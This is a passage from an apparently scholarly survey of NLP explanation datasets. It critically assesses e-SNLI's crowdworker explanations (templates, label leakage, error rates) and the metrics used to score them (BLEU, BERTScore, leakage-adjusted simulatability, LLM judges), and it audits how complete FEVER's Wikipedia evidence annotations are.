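To measure quality, Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen examples themselves, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for correct. An entailment explanation that gave two of three required arguments got two thirds of a point. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one correct argument was enough for full marks. They report error rates of 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs.

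These figures are not very consistent. With equal numbers of each label, the overall rate should be about 12%. It could be as low as 9.62% only if entailment pairs made up less than a fifth of the sample, but a random sample should have contained about a third. So 12% is probably the safer estimate for the whole dataset.

Camburu and colleagues give two reasons for the high error rate on entailment. Workers had an incentive to write little, so they often gave one argument where several were needed. And in many entailment pairs the hypothesis is almost a shortened version of the premise, so workers just repeated the hypothesis. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that this is not strictly an error, since such pairs leave little to explain. The grading was also stricter for entailment, which makes the comparison between labels a little unfair. The 19.55% rate counts incomplete explanations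 as well as false ones.

A stricter test gives a much worse result. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated human explanations into formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed. For e-SNLI, they used entailment pairs and counted both the premise and the explanation as assumptions. Across samples from e-SNLI and two sets of science questions, most explanations were not valid arguments. Some contained clear logical errors, but others only lacked a premise that any reader would supply. Readers judging whether an explanation is convincing would probably forgive that omission, so the finding weakens e-SNLI less as a standard of plausibility than it would if e-SNLI were used as a standard of proof.

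### Recovering the label from the explanation

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the written explanations alone, and it predicted the correct label for 96.83% of the test set. Using a different model, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that e-SNLI's human explanations reveal the label about 97% of the time, compared with about 85% for explanations of the commonsense questions in CoS-E.

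A good explanation should to some extent point towards the right label, but a correct one does not have to reveal it. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Someone who saw only the explanation could not tell which label it was for. A worker could also explain the contradiction by writing that the park cannot be empty of people if a woman is in it, which does reveal the label. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes explanations that reveal the label as dominant in e-SNLI.

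Much of the information about the label comes from set phrases. Camburu and colleagues reported in 2019 that e-SNLI's explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, even after the re-annotation. Typical templates are "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. A reader can tell that "One cannot blick and dax simultaneously" explains a contradiction, even though "blick" and "dax" are nonsense words. Models learn these patterns too. When a model trained on e-SNLI generated explanations for the SNLI test set, only 2.6% of them contained neither a negation nor one of the common templates.

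Camburu and colleagues removed templates that had whole sentences in place of X and Y. Those that remain are supposed to have only the parts that matter, but the difference can be small. One of the examples they use to introduce the dataset has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", and the explanation "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This is close to the banned form with the orange vest taken out. It shows that the leaning matters and the vest doesn't, but gives no reason why leaning over a truck means touching it.

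These texts are difficult to use as a standard because a model that has predicted the label can reproduce the set phrase, even if it puts the wrong words in place of X and Y. *RORA* (2024) warns that explanations that restate or paraphrase the label can mislead automatic scoring, because the scoring model can read off the label without using the reason. Hase and colleagues argue that evaluation should look at what an explanation contributes besides the label, since they don't think revealing the label makes it bad. They score explanations that reveal the label separately from those that don't. Their position is sensible, because an explanation can reveal the label and still give an excellent reason. The 96.83% figure cannot show how often e-SNLI's explanations do both.

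### Explanations without the premise

SNLI's labels are partly predictable from the hypothesis alone, so its explanations might be too. Camburu and colleagues tested this by training a model to write explanations after seeing only the hypothesis. They graded its explanations for the first 100 test pairs, again giving partial credit, and it scored 6.83 out of 100. A similar network that predicted labels from the hypothesis got 66 of the same 100 right. They conclude that it is about ten times harder to rely on shortcuts to produce explanations than to predict labels.

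The factor of ten exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would get about 33 of the labels right but almost none of the explanations, and a correct explanation is hard to write even with both sentences. A model that saw both sentences is a more informative comparison. On the same 100 pairs, it got 80 labels right and wrote about 28 correct explanations. Removing the premise therefore reduced the number of correct labels by about a sixth and the number of correct explanations by three quarters.

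These figures are rough because they come from only 100 pairs, but the gap is large enough to be convincing. It is also compatible with the explanation-only classifier's success, since the label can be easy to recover from a finished explanation even if the explanation is hard to write without the premise. The highlights might not pass a similar test as easily, because in a neutral pair every highlighted word is in the hypothesis, which is still available to a model without the premise.

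### Criticism of SNLI and the templates

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that 67% of SNLI's labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. They attribute this to how SNLI's workers wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a contradiction, workers often used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing. Such regularities are called annotation artefacts.

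In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier based on the language model BERT gets 72% from SNLI's hypotheses alone, compared with the earlier 67%. Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't seem to solve the problem, since the same classifier, still trained on SNLI, gets 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

Before e-SNLI was published, an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Camburu and colleagues' paper criticised the choice of SNLI. The reviewer admired the annotation protocol but recommended rejection, partly because of SNLI's artefacts, and suggested using MultiNLI, a similar dataset with less of the problem. Gururangan and colleagues' figures support this, since the hypothesis alone is enough to predict 53% of MultiNLI's labels. The reviewer also found the example explanations "very templated and lexical" and suspected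 that they might reinforce the artefacts. For example, if thousands of contradictions depend on someone sleeping, thousands of explanations will presumably say that people cannot do something else while asleep.

In their 2019 paper, Camburu and colleagues reply that the templates are "a natural consequence of the task" and of SNLI, and that the collection rules did not require them. Wiegreffe and Marasović largely accept this. They note that other researchers have deliberately collected structured explanations. They recommend embracing the structure where it comes naturally, as long as the dataset's creators warn users about it in the documentation.

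The reply is reasonable, because the question is the same for every NLI pair and English has few short ways to say that one thing does or doesn't follow from another. But the protocol probably also encouraged templates. Workers had to pick out the key words and then write a sentence linking them, and the simplest such sentence is something like "X implies Y".

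## Judging generated explanations against the e-SNLI texts

Models trained on e-SNLI can write explanations, which can be compared with the human ones in the dataset. The simplest comparison is to count the words they share. Camburu and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced e-SNLI and judged the result unreliable.

Camburu and colleagues' first model was a neural network that predicted a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Each test pair has three human explanations, so they used two as references and scored the third on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap. The human explanations scored 22.51 out of 100 and the model's scored 22.40 against the same references, so by this measure the model explained the labels about as well as a person. But when the researchers graded the model's explanations by hand, only 34.68% of those for correctly labelled pairs were right, compared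 with roughly 90% in a sample of human explanations.

### How BLEU can reward a wrong explanation

BLEU comes from machine translation. Let p1 be the share of words in the new text that also appear in a reference, p2 the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p4. Then:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the new text is at least as long as the reference. If the new text is shorter, the penalty is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the new text. Researchers usually multiply the final BLEU score by 100.

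In the e-SNLI pair about the adult with the stick, the hypothesis has the adult walking away empty-handed, and the human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Here are two invented alternatives:

- "You can't be empty-handed if you are carrying something."
- "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is empty-handed."

The first explanation is correct, but it shares only one word and no two-word sequence with the human explanation, so its BLEU is 0. The second is wrong because it leaves out "not". But all 10 of its words are in the human explanation, as are 8 of its 9 two-word sequences, 7 of its 8 three-word sequences and 6 of its 7 four-word sequences. The human explanation has 11 words, so the brevity penalty is 0.905 and BLEU is 82.

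Researchers usually add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, so one explanation without matches does not bring the overall score to 0. But this does not change which explanations contribute matches.

BLEU was of some use for comparing similar models. Camburu and colleagues also trained two models that wrote the explanation first, and a separate network then predicted the label from it. Those models scored 24.14 and 27.58 on BLEU, and 49.8% and 64.27% of their explanations were correct, so BLEU ranked all three models in the right order. But the best model scored five points higher than the human explanation, even though more than a third of its explanations were wrong. This is probably because a model learns the most typical wording in the dataset, which overlaps with other people's explanations more than one person's wording does.

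A much better language model can score far lower. *LiTEx* gave GPT-4o the sentences and the correct label and had it write several explanations for each e-SNLI pair. Its BLEU was about 5, even though each explanation was scored against whichever human one it matched best. The two papers calculated BLEU differently, so this isn't strictly comparable with the 2018 network's 22.40. But much of the gap is probably because the network had learned e-SNLI's phrasing from half a million examples and GPT-4o had not.

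### BERTScore and human ratings

BERTScore is meant to give credit for different words with similar meanings. It uses a language model to convert each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then pairs each word in the generated explanation with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from each word in the reference. BERTScore is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

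BERTScore gives "carrying" some credit for resembling "holds". But the explanation without "not" would almost certainly still score higher than the correct one, because each of its words has a nearly perfect match in the reference and only one reference word has no close match.

In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) tested how well ten automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, agree with human ratings. The ratings covered 3,566 explanations that four models generated for tasks combining images and text. Raters said whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". BERTScore had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at only 0.293.

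One task was a version of e-SNLI with photographs in place of the written premises. On this task, the correlation with raters' rankings of the explanations was 0.189 for BERTScore and 0.139 for BLEU. BERTScore therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in those rankings.

The correlation might be somewhat higher for the original e-SNLI, whose explanations were written for captions. Many of them did not suit the photographs, and similarity to a bad reference is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Kayser and colleagues filtered out many of the bad explanations, but raters still answered "no" or "weak no" for about 17% of the human explanations that remained.

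### FEB and the rule of zero for a wrong label

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, used BERTScore anyway, because it had done best in that study. Their benchmark, FEB, includes e-SNLI and three other datasets, and tests whether models can learn to predict labels and explain them from only 48 examples.

In FEB, an explanation gets a BERTScore of zero if the model predicted the wrong label. The rule comes from Kayser and colleagues, who reasoned that an explanation for a wrong answer must be wrong, though they called this a simplification. The rule stops a model that fails at the task from getting a high score by explaining a few easy cases well.

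Marasović and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from 0 to 100, but only where the model had predicted the right label. The table gives their e-SNLI results for three sizes of T5, an openly available language model, and for the much larger GPT-3. The third column is BERTScore divided by accuracy, which gives the average for pairs the model labelled correctly. The last column is the human rating multiplied by accuracy, which counts explanations for wrongly labelled pairs as zero, as in the BERTScore results.

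| Model | Label accuracy | BERTScore, zero if label wrong | BERTScore, correct labels only | Human rating, correct labels only | Human rating, zero if label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 200 million parameters | 79.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| T5, 770 million | 84.8 | 76.6 | 90.3 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| T5, 2.8 billion | 87.4 | 79.1 | 90.5 | 41.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 65.4 | 59.8 | 91.4 | 42.4 | 27.7 |

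When the label is right, BERTScore is about 90 for every model. It rises by only 1.4 points from the smallest model to GPT-3, while the human rating more than doubles. Because FEB counts BERTScore as zero when the label is wrong, the BERTScores it reports are little more than label accuracy multiplied by 0.9. GPT-3 has the lowest reported BERTScore, but its human rating is about twice that of the smallest T5, even when wrong labels also count as zero in the human ratings.

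For correctly labelled pairs, BERTScore ranks the four models in the same order as people do, so it contains some information about quality. But the differences between the models' scores are so small that they would be easy to overlook or mistake for noise.

The human explanations got an average rating of 77.4, with 87.9 for neutral pairs and 82.5 for contradictions, but only 63.5 for entailment, the label that Camburu and colleagues had also found hardest to explain. So a model that copied the human explanations for entailment pairs word for word would get a perfect BERTScore but a rating of only about 64.

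The rule of zero makes sense for measuring how well a model does the task, but not for finding out why it makes mistakes, since it ignores the explanations of those mistakes. Without the rule, though, a model would get a higher score for an explanation that contradicts its own wrong prediction. Hase and colleagues point out that if the correct label is A and the model predicts B, its explanation will match the human one better if it argues for A.

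### Different reasons for the same label

Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning could give a valid explanation a low score if people gave different reasons for the same label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least 10 explanations for each of 122 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. Unlike e-SNLI's workers, their annotators chose the labels themselves before explaining them.

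In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction. One wrote that the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter because the foliage is dead probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral because the same person might also complain about summer heat.

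The first two annotators agree on the label but make different assumptions. One takes both sentences to be about the same season, and the other infers how the speaker feels about a different season. Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%, whereas *LiTEx* found more than one kind of reasoning in 61.2% of its e-SNLI pairs.

The two figures differ so much largely because the papers count differently. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. *LiTEx* treats "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" as a point about word meaning. Most readers would probably call these the same reason, so 61.2% seems too high an estimate of how often people's reasons really differ. But 13% isn't a good estimate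 for ordinary sentence pairs either, because Jiang and colleagues mostly chose pairs whose labels people had disagreed about.

*LiTEx* also tried to bring models' explanations closer to the human ones. Prompts that described its eight kinds of reasoning and gave examples raised GPT-4o's BLEU score from 5.1 to 7.4. Asking the model to pick out the important words before explaining did not raise the score. The gain suggests that models' explanations differ from the human ones partly because they give different kinds of reasons, though the examples may also have taught GPT-4o to sound more like e-SNLI's workers.

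An explanation that gives a different reason from the reference can be better than the reference. In another pair from *LiTEx*, a person stands outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. One worker wrote that a person near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside, which explains why the person is outside when the task was to explain why they are near the coconuts. A model whose explanation resembled this one would gain points for repeating the mistake.

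### When people prefer the machine's explanation

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked raters which explanation was better, a crowdworker's or GPT-3's. The comparisons covered 250 e-SNLI pairs and two sets of explanations of commonsense questions, CoS-E and the later, more careful ECQA. Three people judged each comparison.

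In the first round, the researchers gave GPT-3 a few of the dataset's own explanations as examples. In the second, they gave it examples they had carefully written themselves. In the third, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each item, and a smaller model, trained on people's judgements of which explanations were acceptable, picked the best. The table gives the percentage preferring the crowdworker's explanation, then the percentage preferring GPT-3's. The remaining percentage were ties.

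| Dataset | Crowd-written examples | Researchers' examples | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 63.6 / 24.8 | 49.6 / 40.7 | 49.9 / 43.2 |
| ECQA | 52.7 / 34.4 | 44.5 / 45.7 | 19.9 / 70.1 |
| CoS-E | 20.3 / 44.8 | 7.2 / 78.9 | 2.9 / 93.5 |

e-SNLI's explanations held up best, and still won narrowly in the last round. In one comparison that GPT-3 won, a man wearing an oven mitt is about to cook some meat, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking something to eat. The crowdworker explained that meat is a food and that an oven mitt implies hot utensils. GPT-3 wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat", and two of the three raters preferred it. The two explanations share a few words, such as "food" and "eat", but no two-word sequence, so GPT-3's would get a BLEU of 0 against the crowdworker's.

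These preferences are rather noisy. In the last round for e-SNLI, Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between raters was only 0.14. The raters may also have responded partly to style. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked people to rate explanations on separate qualities, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar and only 0.05 with new information. GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than e-SNLI's but contained less new information and supported the label less well.

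Models newer than GPT-3 would very likely do better, though some of the early improvement was modest. Jiang and colleagues checked explanations from a later version of GPT-3 for 35 of their difficult pairs and found that only about 60% were both plausible and supportive of the label. But Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, cite an earlier study in which people preferred ChatGPT's explanations of implicit hate speech to human-written ones.

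If people prefer a model's explanations to the references, similarity to the references is no longer a sensible goal. On CoS-E, a model could raise its score by producing explanations more like the ones raters rejected more than nine times out of ten. e-SNLI's references are much better, but a similarity score still penalizes a model's explanation for differing from the reference, even when raters prefer the model's. Human explanations can still be useful as examples of acceptable reasons or for raters to compare with a model's explanations. Kayser and colleagues used them for comparison. Their raters judged each generated explanation alongside a human one without knowing which was which.

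An explanation that raters prefer is not necessarily faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct label and asked it to explain that label, because raters tended to mark down explanations of labels they disagreed with. GPT-3 was therefore not explaining its own decisions. They also found that it could explain answers it had not chosen about as well as those it had.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

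Hase and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, which they call simulatability. This measure doesn't require a human explanation as a reference. They used a T5 model as the observer, or simulator, and trained it to predict the other model's answers.

The simulator makes three predictions for each item: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. An item scores 1 if the simulator is right with the explanation and wrong without it, −1 if the explanation turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

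An explanation could score well just by stating the answer. To control for this, Hase and colleagues divide the items into those where the simulator can get the answer from the explanation alone ("leaking") and those where it cannot. They average the scores within each group, and then average the two results:

LAS = (average for leaking items + average for non-leaking items) / 2

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is measured in percentage points. Suppose 970 explanations leak the answer and improve prediction accuracy by 5 points, while 30 do not leak it and reduce accuracy by 15 points. The average over all 1,000 would be 4.4, but LAS is −5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

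The equal weighting is deliberate, since most explanations leak. But about 97% of e-SNLI's human explanations leak, so half of their LAS score depends on the remaining 3% or so, which are probably unusual.

LAS and BLEU can rank models differently. Two of the models that Hase and colleagues trained on e-SNLI had nearly the same design, but only one had access to the label it was explaining. That model's explanations had a LAS of 4.34, almost the same as the 4.31 for human explanations. The other model's explanations had a LAS of −15.83, which means that they often misled the simulator, yet their BLEU was slightly higher (19.54 against 19.41).

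The highest leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score on e-SNLI was 6.74, for a model that wrote an explanation for each possible label before choosing one. The 95% confidence interval was ±4.53 points, so the score doesn't show that the model explained better than people.

Hase and colleagues also acted as simulators themselves on 600 items. Their scores correlated with the T5 simulator's at 0.29, which is fairly weak support for using a model in place of a person. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the label, so people may rate an explanation as plausible partly because it makes the label obvious.

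An explanation can be false and still help an observer predict a model's answer. The invented model that relies only on the word "sleeping" could generate the explanation that a man cannot play guitar while sleeping, and an observer would correctly predict its answer, "contradiction". A researcher can detect the problem by changing the premise to "A man snores in bed". Someone who believed the explanation would expect a different answer, but the model would still output "contradiction".

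*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this type of test, called counterfactual simulation. People and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, and the researchers measure how much the model's explanation improves their accuracy. In a related test, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that seeing a language model's explanations of its own answers raised other models' accuracy in predicting its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

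These results are encouraging, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the simulator can bypass the explanation. If the simulator could have worked out the answer without the explanation, its success is weak evidence that the explanation was good. It is therefore essential to compare predictions with and without the explanation, as Hase and colleagues did.

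### Language models as raters

Another option is to have a language model judge the explanations instead of a person. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to rate how informative and how clear human explanations were, from 1 to 7. They used 100 explanations from e-SNLI and 200 from two other datasets.

The first human ratings came from crowdworkers, but their agreement was so low (an alpha of 0.139) that trained research assistants replaced them. The assistants reached an alpha of 0.721. Their ratings took 30 hours and cost $450, while ChatGPT's took two hours and cost $2.

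ChatGPT agreed well with the assistants about which e-SNLI explanations were informative when the categories were broad, but its exact ratings often differed from theirs. Its F1 score was 0.88 with two categories (high and low), 0.64 with three, and 0.36 with all seven. Always guessing the most common category would have scored about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

ChatGPT also did poorly at choosing the more informative of two explanations. On e-SNLI, its F1 score was still below 0.40 when the assistants' ratings of the two explanations differed by 3 points out of 7. This seriously limits its use for comparing two good models, whose explanations may differ by much less. People wrote all the explanations in the study, so the results do not show whether ChatGPT would detect a fluent but wrong explanation from another model.

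Later studies are mixed on using language models as judges. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) tested them on explanations of how a classifier identifies iris species, and concluded that they were not ready to replace human judges. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that language models' judgements often correlate moderately or strongly with people's on other tasks, such as rating summaries, but depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

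*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three language models' ratings of explanations with the results of a user study and found no statistically significant correlation. The highest correlation for trustworthiness was 0.507 (p = 0.093), which implies only about 12 data points. That is too few to rule out either a strong relationship or none, so the result is only weak evidence against using language models to rate explanations.

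The disagreement between the three models is more worrying. Trustworthiness ratings from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were strongly correlated (0.862), but Gemma3-27B's ratings had almost no correlation with either (0.012 and −0.088). A researcher who used Gemma could therefore have reached quite different conclusions about which explanations to trust.

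## How the FEVER evidence was collected, and how complete it is

FEVER's annotators had to find sentences in Wikipedia that justified a verdict on a claim. They did not have to write out their reasons, so e-SNLI's stock phrases and half-finished arguments are not a problem here. The main difficulty is that Wikipedia is too large for an annotator with a few minutes per claim to find everything that could count as evidence.

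### Writing and altering the claims

Thorne and colleagues built the dataset in two stages with a team of 50 trained annotators, half of whom worked only on the first stage. Their source was a June 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. They showed annotators random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. For each sentence, the annotator wrote short claims about the page's subject, each stating a single fact.

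Along with the source sentence, annotators saw the first sentence of every page it linked to. This was a compromise between claims that merely reworded the source sentence, which would have been too easy to check, and claims based on annotators' own knowledge, which might have been impossible to check in Wikipedia. For example, one source sentence lists India's neighbours, and the first sentence of the page on China describes it as having the world's largest population. An annotator combined the two to write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

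The annotators then altered their claims in six ways. They could rephrase a claim, negate it, make it more specific or more general, or replace part of it with something similar or dissimilar. "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become "Barack Obama visited France". An altered claim could be true, false or impossible to verify.

Negation caused the most trouble. In trials, most annotators did little more than add "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight claims containing that word to discourage its use. This only partly worked. In *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020) found that 86% of claims with "not" were labelled "refuted", in samples with equal numbers of each label. Such claims make up only about 4% of the data.

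Annotators flagged 6.63% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague or ambiguous, and Thorne and colleagues left these out of the final 185,445 claims.

### What counted as evidence

In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They knew which page the claim came from but not which sentence. If they had known the sentence, they could have just selected it as evidence, which would have shown where the claim came from rather than what justified the verdict.

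The interface showed annotators the introduction to the claim's main page and the introductions to the pages it linked to. They could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. They had no strict time limit, but Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

FEVER annotators had to choose sentences that alone gave strong reason to believe the claim was true or false. If they weren't sure, they had to add whatever information was missing.

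Under this guideline, annotators select evidence that would justify the verdict, whether or not it is what convinced them. For example, the instructions include the claim that Samuel L. Jackson was in the third *Die Hard* film. An annotator who had seen the film would already know the answer, but would still have to find a sentence that mentioned it. People's poor insight into their own mental processes is therefore less of a concern for FEVER than for datasets whose annotators are asked which words influenced them.

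Annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world. Thorne and colleagues illustrate this with the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute it, because people can have two citizenships. Unless annotators found more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship, they were supposed to choose "not enough info". They also could not refute a claim that somebody was a lawyer just because Wikipedia described that person as an actor.

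This rule is hard to apply consistently. The paper's own example of refuting evidence is that Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island. This refutes the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island only if the reader knows that Hawaii is not part of Fiji. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar case from the dataset. The claim puts Sindh in India, and the evidence against it is a sentence about Sindh's importance to Pakistan's industry and shipping. Both verdicts are clearly right, but they depend on geography that the evidence leaves out.

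A successor dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), relaxed the rule because it led to counterintuitive labels. *FEVEROUS* still requires explicit evidence to support a claim, but not to refute one. Under its guidelines, an annotator could probably use the sentence about the Colombian singer to refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian. So even for simple factual claims, whether a sentence counts as evidence depends partly on a choice by the dataset's designers.

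### Evidence sets

Some evidence sets combine sentences from different pages, as with the claim about the Rodney King riots. A claim can also have alternative sets, any of which is enough. The annotators' instructions give the example "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732", with three sentences from Washington's page. The first describes Washington as a soldier and politician, the second says that Congress made Washington commander-in-chief of the Continental Army, and the third gives the date of birth. According to the instructions, the evidence is:

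{sentence 1} or {sentence 2 and sentence 3}

As printed, sentence 1 omits the date of birth, so it doesn't support the whole claim. The date was probably in brackets on the original page and got lost when the text was processed. The example still shows the intended structure, in which every sentence in a set is necessary and any one set is sufficient.

Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% of claims need several sentences together, and that 12.15% have evidence from more than one page. They also report that 31.75% have more than one suitable evidence sentence. This figure is higher because it includes claims for which each sentence would be enough alone.

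The evidence sets are supposed to be minimal, so removing any sentence should leave too little evidence. Atanasova and colleagues tested this by deleting one sentence from the evidence for FEVER claims and asking three annotators whether the rest was still sufficient. The remaining evidence was sufficient in 166 of 600 cases. The deleted sentence was irrelevant in 113 of these and repeated information from the remaining text in the other 53.

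That is 28%, but the figure does not apply to the whole dataset. Atanasova and colleagues used only claims that three fact-checking models had all labelled correctly, and divided the cases equally according to how the models classified the evidence after the deletion. Annotators judged the remaining evidence sufficient in 11% of cases where all three models classified it as insufficient, and in about 40% where all three classified it as sufficient. The overall rate for claims of this kind is probably between those figures, depending on how common each result is. A fair number of FEVER's multi-sentence evidence sets therefore seem to include a sentence that the verdict doesn't need.

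Evidence sets can also leave out information that a reader needs. Annotators could use a page's title to work out who "he" or "it" referred to, but the interface did not record when they did so. This explains cases like the one Tan criticised, where the evidence gives a release date for "It" without naming the album. Thorne and colleagues mention a related problem with the claim "David Beckham was with United". An annotator who knew that the claim came from Beckham's page would easily accept a sentence about Manchester United, but "United" in the claim could also mean United Airlines.

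### How much of the evidence the annotators found

Thorne and colleagues checked the labels and the evidence separately. For the labels, five annotators judged each of 7,506 claims, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68. That is respectable next to the 0.70 reported for SNLI, where the task was easier because annotators were given the premise instead of having to find it.

To check the evidence, the researchers gave 1% of the data to expert annotators. The experts had no suggested time limit and were told to search the whole of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Their selection included 95.42% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had selected (precision), but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the experts' sentences (recall). Recall varied between annotators, and nine had a recall of 70% or less.

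Most of the low recall came from claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor". For this claim, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them listing films. Any film he starred in is enough to support the claim, so an ordinary annotator had little reason to record them all.

The instructions may even have discouraged annotators from finding all the evidence. After finding one piece, they were supposed to continue down the main page and look for more. But when they took supporting sentences from linked pages, they were told to select only the minimum they needed. If several entries were equally relevant, "such as a list of movies", they were to choose the first. The experts had to find everything, so some of the gap between the two groups comes from their instructions rather than their diligence.

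A recall of 72.36% doesn't mean that 28% of claims lack important evidence. Suppose an annotator finds the only evidence sentence for each of nine claims, and one of 35 possible sentences for a tenth. Every claim then has good evidence, but recall is 10/44, or 23%, if it is calculated over all the sentences together, and 90% if it is calculated for each claim and then averaged. Thorne and colleagues don't specify which method they used.

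Finally, the researchers checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct. Of the roughly 20 with errors, only 4 had the wrong label. Most of the others had the right label, but the selected evidence was not sufficient to justify it. FEVER's labels are therefore more reliable than its evidence, which is a drawback when the evidence is used as a standard for judging explanations.

A system can be marked wrong for finding valid evidence that the annotators missed. Thorne and colleagues built a simple fact-checking system and examined 961 of its answers that had been marked wrong because of either the label or the evidence. In 210 of these (22%), the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. In five others, it had found evidence that contradicted the annotators' evidence, sometimes because Wikipedia was inconsistent. For example, two pages gave different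 ranks for the size of Pakistan's economy, 41st and 42nd.

Thorne and colleagues accept that collecting complete evidence isn't feasible. They recommend using FEVER's annotations to score systems automatically during development. For a more reliable evaluation, they suggest having people judge any evidence a system returns that the annotators did not select.

### The 2018 re-annotation

FEVER became the basis of a competition in 2018, with 23 teams and a new test set of 19,998 claims. Afterwards, three organisers and volunteers from the teams reviewed some of the evidence the systems had submitted. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the first 1,003 annotations, which covered 618 claims.

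For claims already labelled "supported" or "refuted", the volunteers found 308 new evidence sets, 280 of which were single sentences. They also found evidence on 87 claims labelled "not enough info", and judged that 44 of these should be "supported" and 43 "refuted". Only three claims had been wrongly labelled "supported" or "refuted".

The proportion of wrong labels found, 14% (87 of 618 claims), is bound to be higher than the proportion in FEVER as a whole. The organisers chose claims on which systems had been marked wrong, favouring those on which more systems had been. Errors in the dataset are one reason many systems might be marked wrong on the same claim, so the method picked out a disproportionate number of these errors, which made it a good way to repair the test set.

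The test set had 6,666 claims labelled "not enough info", so the 87 corrections mean that at least 1.3% of those labels were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the volunteers had looked at only about 3% of the test set. They also reviewed only what the systems had returned, so they could not find evidence that every system had missed.

A later audit, *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used language models instead of volunteers to examine data for training search systems, including 29,096 items from FEVER. Each item pairs a claim with one or more passages known to be relevant and about 20 similar passages assumed to be irrelevant. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checked the supposedly irrelevant passages for mistakes, and the larger GPT-4o rechecked the flagged items.

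GPT-4o confirmed at least one mistake in 3,577 of the FEVER items, or 12%. The figure for Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, was 33%, so FEVER's evidence is far from the least complete. But the 12% isn't a direct estimate of missing evidence. It could be too high, because a passage can be relevant to a claim without being enough to support or refute it. It could also be too low, because GPT-4o didn't check the items that the smaller model had passed, and neither model checked the rest of Wikipedia.

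### Claims with no evidence

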